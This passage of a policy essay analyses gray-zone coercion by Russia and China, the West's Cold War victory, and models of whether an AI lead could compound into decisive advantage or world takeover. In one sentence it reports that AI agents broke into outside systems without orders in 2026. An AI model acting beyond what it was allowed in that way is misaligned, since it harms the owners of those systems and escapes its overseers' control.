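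Russia has denied the sabotage and attached no demand to it. It presumably wants Europeans to stop arming Ukraine, but European military aid rose in 2025, and NATO sent more ships and aircraft to guard the Baltic. If Russia only wanted to keep police busy and make Europeans nervous, it may think the campaign has gone well. *Crisis of Secrecy* (de Buchet, 2025) argues that better attribution has strengthened NATO's response, and that Russia has adapted by carrying out attacks that others can attribute to it but that it never acknowledges.

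The clearest message in this episode came from Washington. According to the *New York Times*, American officials concluded that the parcels were a rehearsal for attacks on cargo planes, and President Biden had his aides warn Moscow privately that the United States would hold Russia responsible for a disaster. The warning identified its sender and what Russia had to stop doing. As of the report in January 2025, no similar fires were known to have followed, though this may be a coincidence.

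### The South China Sea

China claims most of the South China Sea and enforces the claim with coast guard ships and a maritime militia of fishing boats whose crews the state organises. The coast guard's ships are plainly marked, so China presents their work as law enforcement, but it denies more about the militia. In March 2021, when about 200 boats gathered at a reef that the Philippines claims, the Chinese embassy in Manila said they were fishing boats sheltering from rough seas.

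China gained Scarborough Shoal this way in 2012. Chinese and Philippine ships faced each other there for weeks. The Philippines withdrew its ships, believing that both sides had agreed to leave, but the Chinese stayed and have controlled access to the shoal ever since.

China demands that the Philippines tow away an old warship from Second Thomas Shoal. The Philippines deliberately grounded the ship there in 1999 and keeps a few marines aboard. Chinese vessels have rammed supply boats and fired water cannon at them, and a Filipino sailor lost a thumb in a clash in June 2024. The two countries reached an arrangement on supplies the next month, but the Philippines kept its ship there. In 2023, it had also given American forces access to four more bases, partly because of Chinese pressure.

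China did better against Vietnam by making an explicit threat in private. The BBC reported in July 2017 that Hanoi had told the Spanish company Repsol to stop drilling for gas after Beijing threatened to attack Vietnamese bases in the Spratly Islands. Vietnam knew who was threatening it and could easily see what it had to stop.

### Volt Typhoon and the Geneva meeting

The hacking group Volt Typhoon began breaking into American networks in mid-2021, according to *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026). When Microsoft exposed the group in May 2023, the company had only medium confidence that it was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia. In a February 2024 joint advisory, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, American agencies judged with high confidence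 that the hackers were preparing for sabotage, because their targets and behaviour did not fit ordinary spying. CISA, the American civilian cyber defence agency, quotes an intelligence assessment that a cyber strike would aim to deter American military action by slowing decisions, spreading panic and hindering deployments.

Hidden malware can't deter a government that doesn't know about it, so American officials gave China's threat some of its force by exposing the campaign. Beijing publicly denied involvement, at times blaming a criminal group. But at a secret meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese officials linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in the Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*.

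The account comes from unnamed sources. Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* quotes a passage of the report describing the remarks as "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", but most of the Americans present took them as an admission. WLS-AM's *China admits conducting cyberattacks against US* (2025) quotes the China specialist Dakota Cary, who thought an official would say this only on instructions from the top of Xi Jinping's government.

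Even on that reading, the remark established only who was responsible, not how far China wanted support for Taiwan reduced or what China would do in return. A year later Washington announced arms sales to Taiwan worth about $11 billion. China may care more about what an American president would do in a war over the island, and that has not been tested.

The Volt Typhoon hackers have kept working to stay hidden. When the FBI disrupted one of their networks of hijacked routers in December 2023, the hackers were already building another (DiMolfetta, 2026, *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*). The telecoms company Lumen described the new network in October 2026. The hackers reached each target through a new chain of up to six hijacked devices and rented servers (McLaughlin, 2026, *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers*).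 They could build a chain in under two minutes, and they concentrated on Hawaii, California and Texas (The Vanguard USA, 2026, *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network*).

China could want this secrecy and still want to send a threat. It can let Washington know that it has access to some American networks but hide which ones, much as a nuclear state can announce how many submarines it has but hide where they are. Ferren, Segal and Doshi, in *The Cyber Gap*, think China wants leverage in peacetime as well as the ability to wreak havoc in a conflict. So far China has won no visible concession with that leverage.

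### Taking something quietly and forcing a concession

Analysts use the term "gray zone" for hostile action between ordinary competition and open war. A state acting in the gray zone needs to send a clear message if it wants to win a concession, but not if it wants to take something.

| Action | Aim | Did it need the target's agreement? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia in Crimea, 2014 | Territory | No | Russia took it |
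| China at Scarborough Shoal, 2012 | Control of the shoal | No | China took control |
| Volt Typhoon's intrusions | Access to American networks | No | Access continued after exposure |
| Russia in the Donbas, 2014–22 | A special status for the region | Yes | Ukraine signed but did not fully comply |
| Sabotage in Europe | Probably less aid for Ukraine | Yes | Aid rose |
| China at Second Thomas Shoal | Removal of a ship | Yes | The ship stayed |
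| The Geneva remark | Probably less support for Taiwan | Yes | No visible concession |

These cases support the claim that gray-zone action is better at taking things than at forcing concessions. Altman's data on territory also support it, with 112 land grabs and only 13 cessions won by publicly declared threats. But these figures include open seizures and leave out private threats, which may have worked more often. They also mostly show how states gained land, not how likely each method was to succeed. Quiet seizures can fail, as Pakistan's did at Kargil with disguised soldiers, and a private threat worked against Vietnam.

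The comparison is not quite fair either. Russia and China chose to take things that were poorly defended, but their demands concerned matters their targets cared about a great deal, so an open threat might have failed just as badly. Some of the aims in the table are also guesses, because the operations were deniable.

The more serious limit for an AI leader is that Ukraine and the Philippines have no nuclear weapons. Against a nuclear-armed rival, a leader could quietly copy data, or damage an AI datacentre to delay the rival's work. It could cause the delay without sending any message, but the delay would end once the rival repaired the damage. To make the rival stop for good, the leader would have to admit what it was doing and explain its terms.

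### What AI could do to deniability

AI could help investigators trace an operation by comparing ship movements, payments and computer code on a much larger scale. It could also help attackers forge that evidence. No known crisis between nuclear states has depended on either ability, so forecasts rely on reasoning and a few older cases.

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) models a defender that wants to punish only the guilty state but has unreliable evidence of who attacked. When one state becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, which gives the others more freedom to attack.

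Suppose an AI leader carries out nine of every ten attacks on a country, a second state carries out the tenth, and investigators name the right one 80% of the time. When they name the second state, the chance that it is guilty is 31% (0.08 out of 0.08 + 0.18). That chance would rise to 92% if AI raised their accuracy to 99%, and fall to 14% if forged evidence lowered it to 60%. When they name the leader, they are right 97% of the time at 80% accuracy. A very active AI leader therefore has little deniability to lose, and it might also be blamed for other states' attacks.

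Better attribution would do less against a government that doesn't mind being identified, as in much of the Russian campaign in Europe. It could also make tacit collusion harder. In 1951 Washington could keep the Soviet pilots secret because few outsiders could have found them. Winter-Levy points out that commercial satellites, smartphones and private investigators now expose many covert operations. If AI lets any news organisation do the same within hours, two governments that want to ignore a clash may be unable to.

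Forgery would probably weaken public evidence more than secret intelligence. A government with its own sources inside a rival may still know who attacked it, but allies shown only a video or a server log would have more reason to doubt that evidence. Even an exposed forgery can be useful. Cormac and Aldrich note that the KGB hoped its exposed forgeries would still remind foreign leaders of things the Americans had really done.

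Because AI agents broke into outside systems without orders in 2026, a government could also plausibly blame a deliberate intrusion on a malfunctioning agent. The rival might accept this excuse to avoid a confrontation, as Washington kept quiet about the Soviet pilots. But if governments use the excuse often, rivals will stop believing it even when it is true.

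## How the West prevailed in the Cold War without nuclear use

The Soviet Union lost far more between 1989 and 1991 than any nuclear state has lost to a gray-zone campaign. Communist governments fell across Eastern Europe, Germany reunified inside NATO, and the Soviet Union split into 15 countries. Russia, the largest, kept about three-quarters of the territory and half the people. The Soviet armed forces did not use any of their more than 30,000 nuclear warheads to prevent these losses.

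The United States could not safely have demanded any of this. Whether an AI leader could bring about something similar depends on how much Western pressure contributed to it.

### How far behind the Soviet economy was

The CIA estimated that Soviet output was between 50% and 60% of American output in the 1970s and early 1980s. The Swedish economist Anders Åslund thought the true figure was closer to a third. The economic historian Angus Maddison later put it at 44% in 1975 and 34% in 1990. Estimates varied because planners set Soviet prices, which made the value of Soviet goods hard to measure. On Maddison's figures, the United States, Western Europe and Japan together produced about seven times as much as the Soviet Union in 1990.

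*Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* (2018), by the political scientist Marc Trachtenberg, defends the CIA and the economists it relied on against the frequent accusation by scholars that the agency missed the Soviet economic decline. Those economists had seen growth slowing for years. The CIA probably got the size of the economy wrong, but it correctly tracked the fall in growth from about 5% a year in the 1960s to about 2% in the early 1980s.

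Estimates of the Soviet military burden depend on the estimated size of the Soviet economy. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the defence share of output, to between 11% and 13%, after learning that Soviet weapons cost much more than it had thought. By the mid-1980s its estimate was 15% to 17%, against about 6% in the United States. But if the Soviet economy was 34% as large as America's rather than 55%, the same military spending would be 26% of output rather than 16%. The Soviet government published a defence budget of about 20 billion roubles until 1989, when Gorbachev admitted that the true figure was 77 billion.

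### Embargo, pipeline and missile defence

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep weapons and militarily useful technology from communist countries. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and every member had to agree to any exception to its lists. The Soviet Union got around the controls by theft and smuggling. In the early 1980s a Japanese and a Norwegian company secretly supplied machine tools that helped Soviet shipyards make quieter submarine propellers.

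CoCom made technology slower and more expensive to get. It is hard to say how much this mattered, because Soviet managers also made poor use of the technology they had. A factory that met its output target gained little by stopping production to install better machines.

The allies quarrelled most over a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan barred American companies from supplying equipment for it. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies using American designs under licence, much as Washington now claims authority over foreign-made chips. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy told their companies to honour their contracts. They also pointed out that Reagan still allowed grain sales to Moscow. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November, and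 the gas began to flow in 1984.

The threat of sanctions may have achieved more than the sanctions did. On 10 December 1981, three days before Poland declared martial law, KGB chief Yuri Andropov told the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee, that Soviet troops should stay out of Poland even if the opposition trade union Solidarity took power. One of his reasons was that the West had already agreed on economic and political sanctions that would be a heavy burden on the Soviet Union. The Soviet army was also fighting in Afghanistan, so sanctions were not the only deterrent.

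Reagan raised American defence spending by more than a third in real terms. In March 1983 he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to shoot down nuclear missiles, partly from space. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the historian Sarah Paine quotes Gorbachev telling the Politburo, a year after he took power, that the Americans were using Soviet fear of SDI "to exhaust us". But the CIA found that Soviet weapons purchases had barely grown since the mid-1970s. The arms-control researcher Pavel Podvig, using a Soviet official's papers, found that the Soviet response to SDI was largely made up of projects already under way. SDI worried Soviet leaders without making them spend much more.

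### Oil, grain and loans

In *Collapse of an Empire* (2007), Yegor Gaidar, who ran Russia's market reforms in 1992, blamed the Soviet collapse on oil and grain. Soviet farms could not feed the cities, so by the mid-1980s the country was importing more than 40 million tonnes of grain a year and paying for it largely with oil. In September 1985 Saudi Arabia stopped limiting its output to support the oil price, which fell from nearly $30 a barrel in late 1985 to about $10 the next summer.

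Gaidar put the Soviet loss from falling oil prices at $20 billion a year, which looks high. The Soviet Union sold roughly 1.5 million barrels a day for hard currency, worth about $15 billion a year at $28 a barrel. At the average 1986 price of about $14, it would have lost closer to $8 billion, still a large sum for a government that needed dollars to import grain.

Some writers credit Washington with persuading the Saudis to crash the oil price. The Saudis had their own reason to do it, since defending the price had cut their output to about a quarter of its peak. In April 1986 Vice-President George Bush went to Riyadh, worried that cheap oil was hurting American producers.

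Moscow borrowed to cover the gap until commercial banks largely stopped lending in 1989, and then it turned to Western governments. Gaidar argues that this constrained Gorbachev in Eastern Europe, because sending in the army would have ended any hope of credit. The West gained one of its largest concessions, Soviet acceptance that a united Germany could belong to NATO, by paying for it. West Germany guaranteed a loan of 5 billion marks in mid-1990, and Gorbachev agreed to the NATO terms weeks later. In September West Germany promised 12 billion marks more, plus an interest-free loan of 3 billion, mostly to pay for bringing Soviet troops home.

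### How much credit Western coercion deserves

*Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2000) argues that material decline drove the change in Soviet foreign policy. Companies in rich countries were by then spreading research and production across borders through subsidiaries, joint ventures and subcontractors. The Soviet bloc was outside these networks and fell further behind in the technology its army needed. Brooks and Wohlforth think this shift put much more pressure on Soviet leaders than earlier scholars had assumed, and that even conservatives in the political leadership agreed they needed to shrink the military and cut the costs of empire.

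The political scientist Robert English objects that Gorbachev's ideas had developed for decades among reform-minded Soviet intellectuals, and that another leader could have responded to the same problems differently. Wohlforth, in *Ideology and the Cold War*, answers a similar argument by rejecting the simple choice between power and ideology. Scholars also disagree about how isolated the Soviet economy was. *Red Globalization* (2014), by the historian Oscar Sanchez-Sibony, describes a middle-income country that wanted to trade and was often at the mercy of world markets, which fits Gaidar's account better.

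The historian Stephen Kotkin, in *Armageddon Averted* (2001), gives much less weight to outside pressure. He thinks the Soviet Union was stagnant but stable and could have lasted for years. Gorbachev set out to revive socialism and instead dismantled the party and the planning system that held the country together. Officials then abandoned the state and often took its assets with them.

| Explanation | Best evidence | Main difficulty | Credit to Western coercion |
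|---|---|---|---|
| Material decline (Brooks and Wohlforth) | Leaders who disagreed on much else accepted the need for cuts | Poorer communist states survived | Moderate: competing with the West made decline costly, but no single threat was decisive |
| Oil and grain (Gaidar) | The shortage of hard currency grew after 1985 | Other oil exporters kept their regimes | Small before 1989, larger once Moscow needed Western loans |
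| Gorbachev and the elites (Kotkin) | The state fell apart after he loosened party control | Does not explain why reform seemed urgent | Little: Western prosperity mattered more as an example |
| Reagan's pressure | Gorbachev's remarks to the Politburo about SDI | Soviet weapons spending barely responded | Large |

The timing also counts against the Reagan explanation. In November 1983, when his pressure was near its height, Moscow walked out of arms-control talks. Its largest concessions came from 1988 to 1990, after American defence spending had begun to fall and relations had improved. Between those dates, the Soviet leadership changed. Three general secretaries died in 28 months, and the Politburo chose Gorbachev in March 1985 without knowing what he would do.

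Economic decline best explains why Soviet leaders wanted to retrench, and rivalry with the West made that decline harder to bear. But the decline does not explain why the Soviet state collapsed. Cuba lost about a third of its output after Soviet aid ended, and North Korea went through a famine in the 1990s, yet both regimes survived. The historian Jeremi Suri combines the explanations in stages. A crisis weakened old orthodoxies, and leaders then made choices that led to the collapse, though most of them did not understand the consequences. On this account, Western pressure contributed to the crisis but had much less influence on what followed.

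### Why the warheads did not help

The Soviet Union had no useful target for its nuclear weapons, because the people who broke it up were mostly its own citizens. They included Baltic nationalists, striking miners and Boris Yeltsin, whom voters elected president of the Russian republic in June 1991. Katz's *The Decline of Soviet Power* quotes Gorbachev's warning that ethnic tension could endanger "the destiny and integrity of our state". In December 1991 more than 90% of Ukrainian voters chose independence, and a week later the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus declared that the Soviet Union no longer existed.

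Western governments also avoided giving Moscow reason to think it was under attack. Bush, by then president, refused to gloat when the Berlin Wall opened. In Kyiv on 1 August 1991 he warned Ukrainians against "suicidal nationalism", partly because he feared what would happen to Soviet nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union broke up. The United States had wanted Eastern Europe free since the 1940s, but it can hardly have coerced the Soviet break-up, since its president was still arguing against it four months beforehand.

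Soviet leaders did use some force at home. Troops killed about 20 people in Tbilisi in April 1989, more than 100 in Baku in January 1990 and 14 in Vilnius in January 1991. After Vilnius, the European Parliament held up food aid, crowds protested in Moscow, and Gorbachev did not continue the crackdown. That August, hardliners detained him and sent tanks into Moscow, but officers balked at storming the Russian parliament and the coup failed within three days. During the coup it was unclear who controlled the nuclear launch system, so the Soviet collapse was dangerous for everyone even though no outside power forced it.

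The Soviet nuclear arsenal may have made retreat easier. Gorbachev could give up the buffer of allied states in Eastern Europe without expecting an invasion, because the Soviet Union could still destroy any invader. If so, an AI leader that wanted a rival to retreat peacefully would do better to leave the rival confident in its deterrent.

### Amodei's "eternal 1991"

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, drew on this precedent in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposes an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies secures the AI supply chain, develops AI quickly and denies its adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use its military superiority as a stick and a share of AI's benefits as a carrot. As more countries joined, the most hostile would become so isolated that they would be better off giving up the competition. Amodei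 hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the political theorist Francis Fukuyama's claim that liberal democracy had triumphed looked right.

Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, gives the plan more detail. He wants members to share chips, defend each other and reject AI-powered repression. Each would keep full authority over its own affairs, and ideally the whole world would join. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes this as Cold War logic applied to AI. Anthropic argued in a 2026 paper on US–China competition that democracies already lead in computing power and mainly have to avoid squandering that lead.

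In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) group this view with others that expect the first state with superintelligence to dominate the rest. They note that some people with such views would use a coalition's lead to press rivals diplomatically, without a disabling strike. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, would have the United States offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's internal affairs in return for limits on the spread of superintelligence.

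Amodei's terms would be harder for Beijing to accept, because to join, a government that relies on AI surveillance would have to change how it rules. He also hopes that uncensored AI could help dissidents undermine dictators. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he supported using democracies' intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". China's rulers could reasonably take that as a plan for regime change, the demand least likely to work against a nuclear state.

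Other critics doubt that the coalition could reach such a position. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests because he thinks both sides would lose control of such systems if they raced to build them. Mateusz, writing for Convergence Analysis, points out that the strategy relies on China being unable to catch up, so the coalition might have only a short time to make its lead last. Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* argues that countries left out of writing the rules are unlikely to cooperate.

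By September 2026 Amodei was also asking AI developers to slow the rate at which their models improve (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei 2026). According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, his last step is coordination between democracies and authoritarian states, on condition that China does not overtake the United States and its allies. He still wanted Washington to withhold chips. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry rejected the essay. A rival that sees even a proposal to slow down as an attempt to defeat it is unlikely to trust the incentives the coalition offers.

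### Could an AI leader repeat it?

Western governments kept up their pressure on the Soviet Union for over 40 years, through eight American presidents before Bush. AI might let a leader outgrow its rival much faster, but economic pressure was only part of how the West prevailed. Soviet citizens took decades to lose faith in the system, and Gorbachev came to power only after a generation of Soviet leaders had died. An AI leader could not count on a rival choosing someone like him.

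China also starts from a much stronger position than the Soviet Union did. Its economy is a little under two-thirds the size of America's at market exchange rates, and larger after adjusting for prices. It is the world's largest manufacturer, so it is central to the production networks that left the Soviet Union behind. More than 90% of its people are Han Chinese, and its provinces, unlike the Soviet republics, have no constitutional right to secede.

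China's leaders have studied the Soviet collapse to avoid repeating it. The Chinese Communist Party commissioned years of research on it and made officials watch a documentary about its lessons. In a speech soon after taking power in 2012, Xi Jinping blamed the collapse on lost ideological conviction and the party's loss of control over the army, and complained that nobody had been man enough to resist. He has since tightened party control over the army, the internet and private business. An outside power that openly hoped for a similar collapse in China would give him another reason to tighten it.

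Vladimir Putin has called the Soviet collapse the greatest geopolitical catastrophe of the century. His government paid off most of Russia's foreign debt, built up reserves and turned the country from a grain importer into the world's largest wheat exporter. These steps removed much of the dependence that Gaidar described and helped Russia withstand the sanctions imposed after 2022. Russia has been less careful about military spending, which now takes about 7% of its output, though that is still less than half the share the CIA estimated for the Soviet Union.

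AI could also prevent a rival regime from falling the way the Soviet one did. Amodei observes that autocracies still need people to carry out their orders, and that there are limits to what people will do. The August 1991 Soviet coup failed largely because officers would not attack a crowd. A government with automated surveillance and armed drones would depend much less on such officers, so the technology that gave an AI leader its advantage could make a rival's regime harder to bring down from within.

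Even in 1991 the West's advantage was incomplete and temporary. Russia inherited the Soviet arsenal, and within 25 years it was seizing territory from a neighbour while its nuclear weapons kept NATO out of the fighting.

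## Whether small economic and technological gains compound

The West needed more than 40 years to outlast the Soviet Union. An AI leader might need less time if each gain made the next one easier. A lead too small to alarm anyone could then become very large without the leader crossing a red line.

A steady difference in growth would take a long time to open a decisive gap. If the leader grew by 8% a year and its rival by 3%, the ratio of the leader's economy to its rival's would rise by a factor of 1.6 in ten years and 2.6 in twenty. Washington hasn't been able to get its way with Moscow despite an economic lead of almost 15 to one, so a decisive gap would presumably have to be at least that large. The table shows how fast the leader would have to grow each year to open gaps of various sizes, if the two economies started out equal and the rival grew by 3%.

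| Gap | In 5 years | In 10 years | In 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 18% | 10% | 7% |
| 5 to 1 | 42% | 21% | 12% |
| 15 to 1 | 77% | 35% | 18% |
| 100 to 1 | 159% | 63% | 30% |

To open a 15-to-one gap in five years, the leader's economy would have to double about every 15 months. No large economy has sustained even 18% annual growth for that long. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* says advanced AI could plausibly bring growth in the tens of percent a year. At 30% a year, the leader would be about ten times as large as its rival after a decade. Most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

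### How one gain could pay for the next

These calculations use a fixed growth rate for the leader, but a lead could raise that rate. Better AI could do some of AI researchers' work, so the leader's models would improve faster. Better models attract more customers, whose fees pay for more chips and whose use shows developers where the models fail. The leader can also slow its rival by withholding inputs, as the United States does with chips.

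Tom Davidson works through the economic version in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). An economy today can't use its output to make more workers, at least not quickly. If AI and robots could do all the work, it could, and more output would buy more labour, which would produce more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. Davidson illustrates this with the formula

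*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is the starting size of the economy, *t* is the number of years and *k* sets how strongly size feeds growth. Suppose the leader's economy is twice the size of its rival's and starts out growing at 4% a year, while the rival's grows at 2%. After 20 years the leader is six times as large, and after 24 years it is 26 times as large. The formula gives infinite output in year 25, so it must fail before then. But it shows how a lead could look harmless for two decades and then open very quickly.

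### A model of decisive economic advantage

Whether a lead grows depends on whether this feedback is stronger than everything that wears the lead down. Sytsma's RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) models that comparison for two economies, a leader and a follower, with AI that can do any work a person can. He calls a lead decisive when it keeps widening and the follower can't realistically close it.

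Sytsma tracks the gaps between the two economies in technology (*x*), in how widely they use AI (*z*) and in hardware (*h*). The gaps are logarithms, so zero means the two are equal and 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much. Each year they change as follows:

change in *x* = φ + λ₁*x* + β × (the smaller of *z* and *h*)

change in *z* = ξ + ρ*x* + λ₂*z* − τ × (the amount by which *z* exceeds *h*, if it does)

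change in *h* = ψ + μ*y* + λ₃*h*

- φ, ξ and ψ are the leader's head start, which lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades.
- β is how much the leader learns from using AI.
- ρ is how much better AI leads to wider use.
- μ is how much of the leader's extra income goes into hardware, where *y* is the gap in income per person.
- τ holds back the use of AI when there is too little hardware to run it.
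- λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ are the rates at which each gap shrinks or grows by itself.

Sytsma always sets λ₂ and λ₃ to negative values, because followers catch up. He lets λ₁ be positive in some cases, which means better AI speeds up the leader's research by more than copying helps the follower.

Suppose hardware is plentiful and the gaps in technology and use would each shrink by about 20% a year on their own (λ₁ = λ₂ = −0.2). The lead still grows if β × ρ is greater than λ₁ × λ₂, which is 0.04 here. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the gaps eventually shrink by about 10% a year. If both are 0.3, the gaps eventually grow by about 10% a year. Nobody has measured β or ρ for AI that can replace human workers, so any prediction of whether the lead would grow or shrink depends on guessed values.

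If hardware is scarce, the leader has to spend its extra income on more of it. If its hardware lead also shrinks by 20% a year, its overall lead grows only if μ is above about 0.033, even with the strongest learning effect Sytsma considers (β = 1). This means investing roughly an extra 3% of GDP in AI infrastructure every year. By comparison, he puts global spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025 at a few tenths of a percent of world output.

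### What the simulations found

Sytsma used the model to simulate 20 years 4,000 times, drawing most of the inputs at random from wide ranges. He singled out runs with an extreme lead, in which the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's, though a lead can be decisive in his sense without being that large. The leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to reach that ratio in 20 years. Lowering the threshold to 50 times barely changed the results.

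| Head start | Lead faded | Lead grew, but not to 100 times | Lead reached 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22% | 36% | 42% |
| 6 months | 21% | 30% | 49% |
| 12 months | 20% | 29% | 51% |
| 24 months | 21% | 19% | 60% |

The table averages his results for economies where investment responds quickly and economies where it responds slowly. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the lead faded. In runs where the lead grew but stayed below 100 times, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

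These percentages depend on the values Sytsma chose to test, so they should not be read as probabilities. Because Sytsma drew λ₁ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, about five-eighths of his runs assumed that AI research would be self-reinforcing. Those runs include 1,942 of the 2,024 in which the lead reached 100 times. In the other 1,500 or so, the lead faded more than half the time and reached 100 times in only 82 runs, or about 5%. Of those, 80 depended on reinvestment in hardware and two on learning from use alone.

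The upper limit of 0.50 also rests on guesswork. Sytsma started from estimates that automating AI research would speed up software progress three to six times, then assumed that half of that progress matters and that a quarter of the resulting lead remains after rivals copy it. At 0.50, the technology gap doubles in less than a year and a half. If only 5% of the lead remained after copying, the limit would be about 0.1, and doubling would take about seven years.

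Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times richer. Restricting the leader's advanced hardware and slowing its building of more prevented a 100-fold gap in 30% to 93% of cases without self-reinforcing research, depending on how harsh the restrictions were, but in only 3% to 12% of cases with it. Limiting the spread of the leader's AI in other markets worked much less well. Acting earlier usually helped, and strong early restrictions prevented a 100-fold gap in about a quarter of cases with self-reinforcing research. All of these measures require the follower to control something the leader needs, as China does with rare earths but Pakistan and North Korea do not.

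Several of the model's simplifications probably exaggerate the danger of a runaway lead. It has no trade in goods, so the follower can't buy the leader's better products and learn from them. It also keeps every rate constant. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster the further behind they fell, fewer leads would run away, and those that did would level off at a very large but finite gap. He also assumes that the leader never loses control of its AI. If AI only partly replaced human workers, the feedback would be weaker while people still did much of the work, though he finds that a decisive lead would remain possible.

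### Kokotajlo's argument and the mistake he found in it

If progress sped up enough, a lead of a few months might be worth as much as a lead of decades used to be. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, AI forecaster Kokotajlo (2019) started from AI researcher Paul Christiano's forecast that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. For example, the Germany of 1939 would probably have beaten the combined armies of 1910. At 10 to 100 times the speed, 30 years of progress would take 0.3 to 3 years, so a lead of that length might be enough for such a conquest.

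Kokotajlo argued that a single project could take the lead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, which skeptics usually said no project could do. If every project can use all published ideas and each keeps some of its own secret, the project with the most secrets has the most ideas to work with, even if it produces only a small share of the total. He put the chance that one AI project would become able to take over the world in this way at 30% or more.

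He later explained in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the leader has 90 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival finds 30 a year, the leader is three years ahead. If progress speeds up tenfold and the rival finds 300 a year, the same 90 ideas give the leader a lead of less than four months. The leader would need 900 to stay three years ahead.

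If every project kept all its ideas secret, the leader would stay the same amount of time ahead. But if most of the leader's progress comes from published ideas that help everyone, its lead in time shrinks as progress speeds up. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a period of accelerating progress would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the 20th century. He still thought a single company could do it if it did about 30% of the important research at the start. Christiano had agreed that a major power, though not a company, could plausibly pull far enough ahead to win a war easily.

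Neither Kokotajlo's comparisons nor Aschenbrenner's main example, the 1991 Gulf War, involves an opponent that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. In that war, an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's lost 292 people and killed at least 20,000 Iraqi soldiers. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence would defeat nuclear forces too. If the weaker side kept its ability to launch a second strike, it could still refuse to surrender anything vital.

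### What would wear a lead down

Davidson considers the spread of technology the best objection to his own argument. Japan and China grew quickly in the 20th century by adopting technology that richer countries had already developed. He points out that DeepSeek's R1 model drew on American training methods, and that OpenAI made its o1 model easier to copy just by publishing a graph of how performance improved with more computing. Distillation and open-weight models also spread AI, and a buyer can take apart a robot or a chip to learn how it works.

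A government could try to stop this, but Davidson expects American AI companies to compete to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's workers and factories are. For example, American AI would teach German workers to build robots in German factories, and the robots would stay in Germany. He thinks a country could outgrow the world only if it made a large, coordinated effort to block such sales.

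In a LessWrong discussion of the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one commenter replied that leaks would stop once AI systems did the research, because no human would know the secrets and no human spy could join the team. That is possible, but after the Hugging Face break-in it is too early to assume that AI systems would keep secrets better than people.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries rise more by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy, which takes decades, than by dominating the industry that invents it. Germany led the world in chemicals before the First World War, but the United States pulled ahead in productivity because it used machine tools more widely. Japan did very well in memory chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s, but the United States made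 better use of computers. On this view, an AI leader's early profits matter less than how many of its offices and factories change how they work. A rival with slightly worse models could end up ahead by using them more widely, which is close to Beijing's current strategy.

Other countries could also combine against the leader. Davidson calculates that if growth depends on the size of an economy, a country must start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest, because the others could trade among themselves and grow as one economy. The United States has about a quarter of world output, and more than half with its allies, so the allies would largely decide the outcome. They might hesitate to side with it, because after their bloc outgrew the rest of the world, it could split and the larger part could outgrow the smaller. Kokotajlo doubts that rivals would share AI research easily,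 because much of it depends on a few talented people talking face to face.

### How large the lead is, and whether AI is speeding up AI research

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests to score models. Every model to set a new record on it since 2023 has been American. Chinese models reached the same scores an average of seven months later, with a range of four to 14 months. That comparison ends in December 2025, but Epoch AI's figures for spring 2026 look similar. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April, scored 151.6, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro had beaten five months earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro came out three days after Kimi K2.6 and scored 159.4. Each score is uncertain by several points either way, so the gap could be much smaller or larger.

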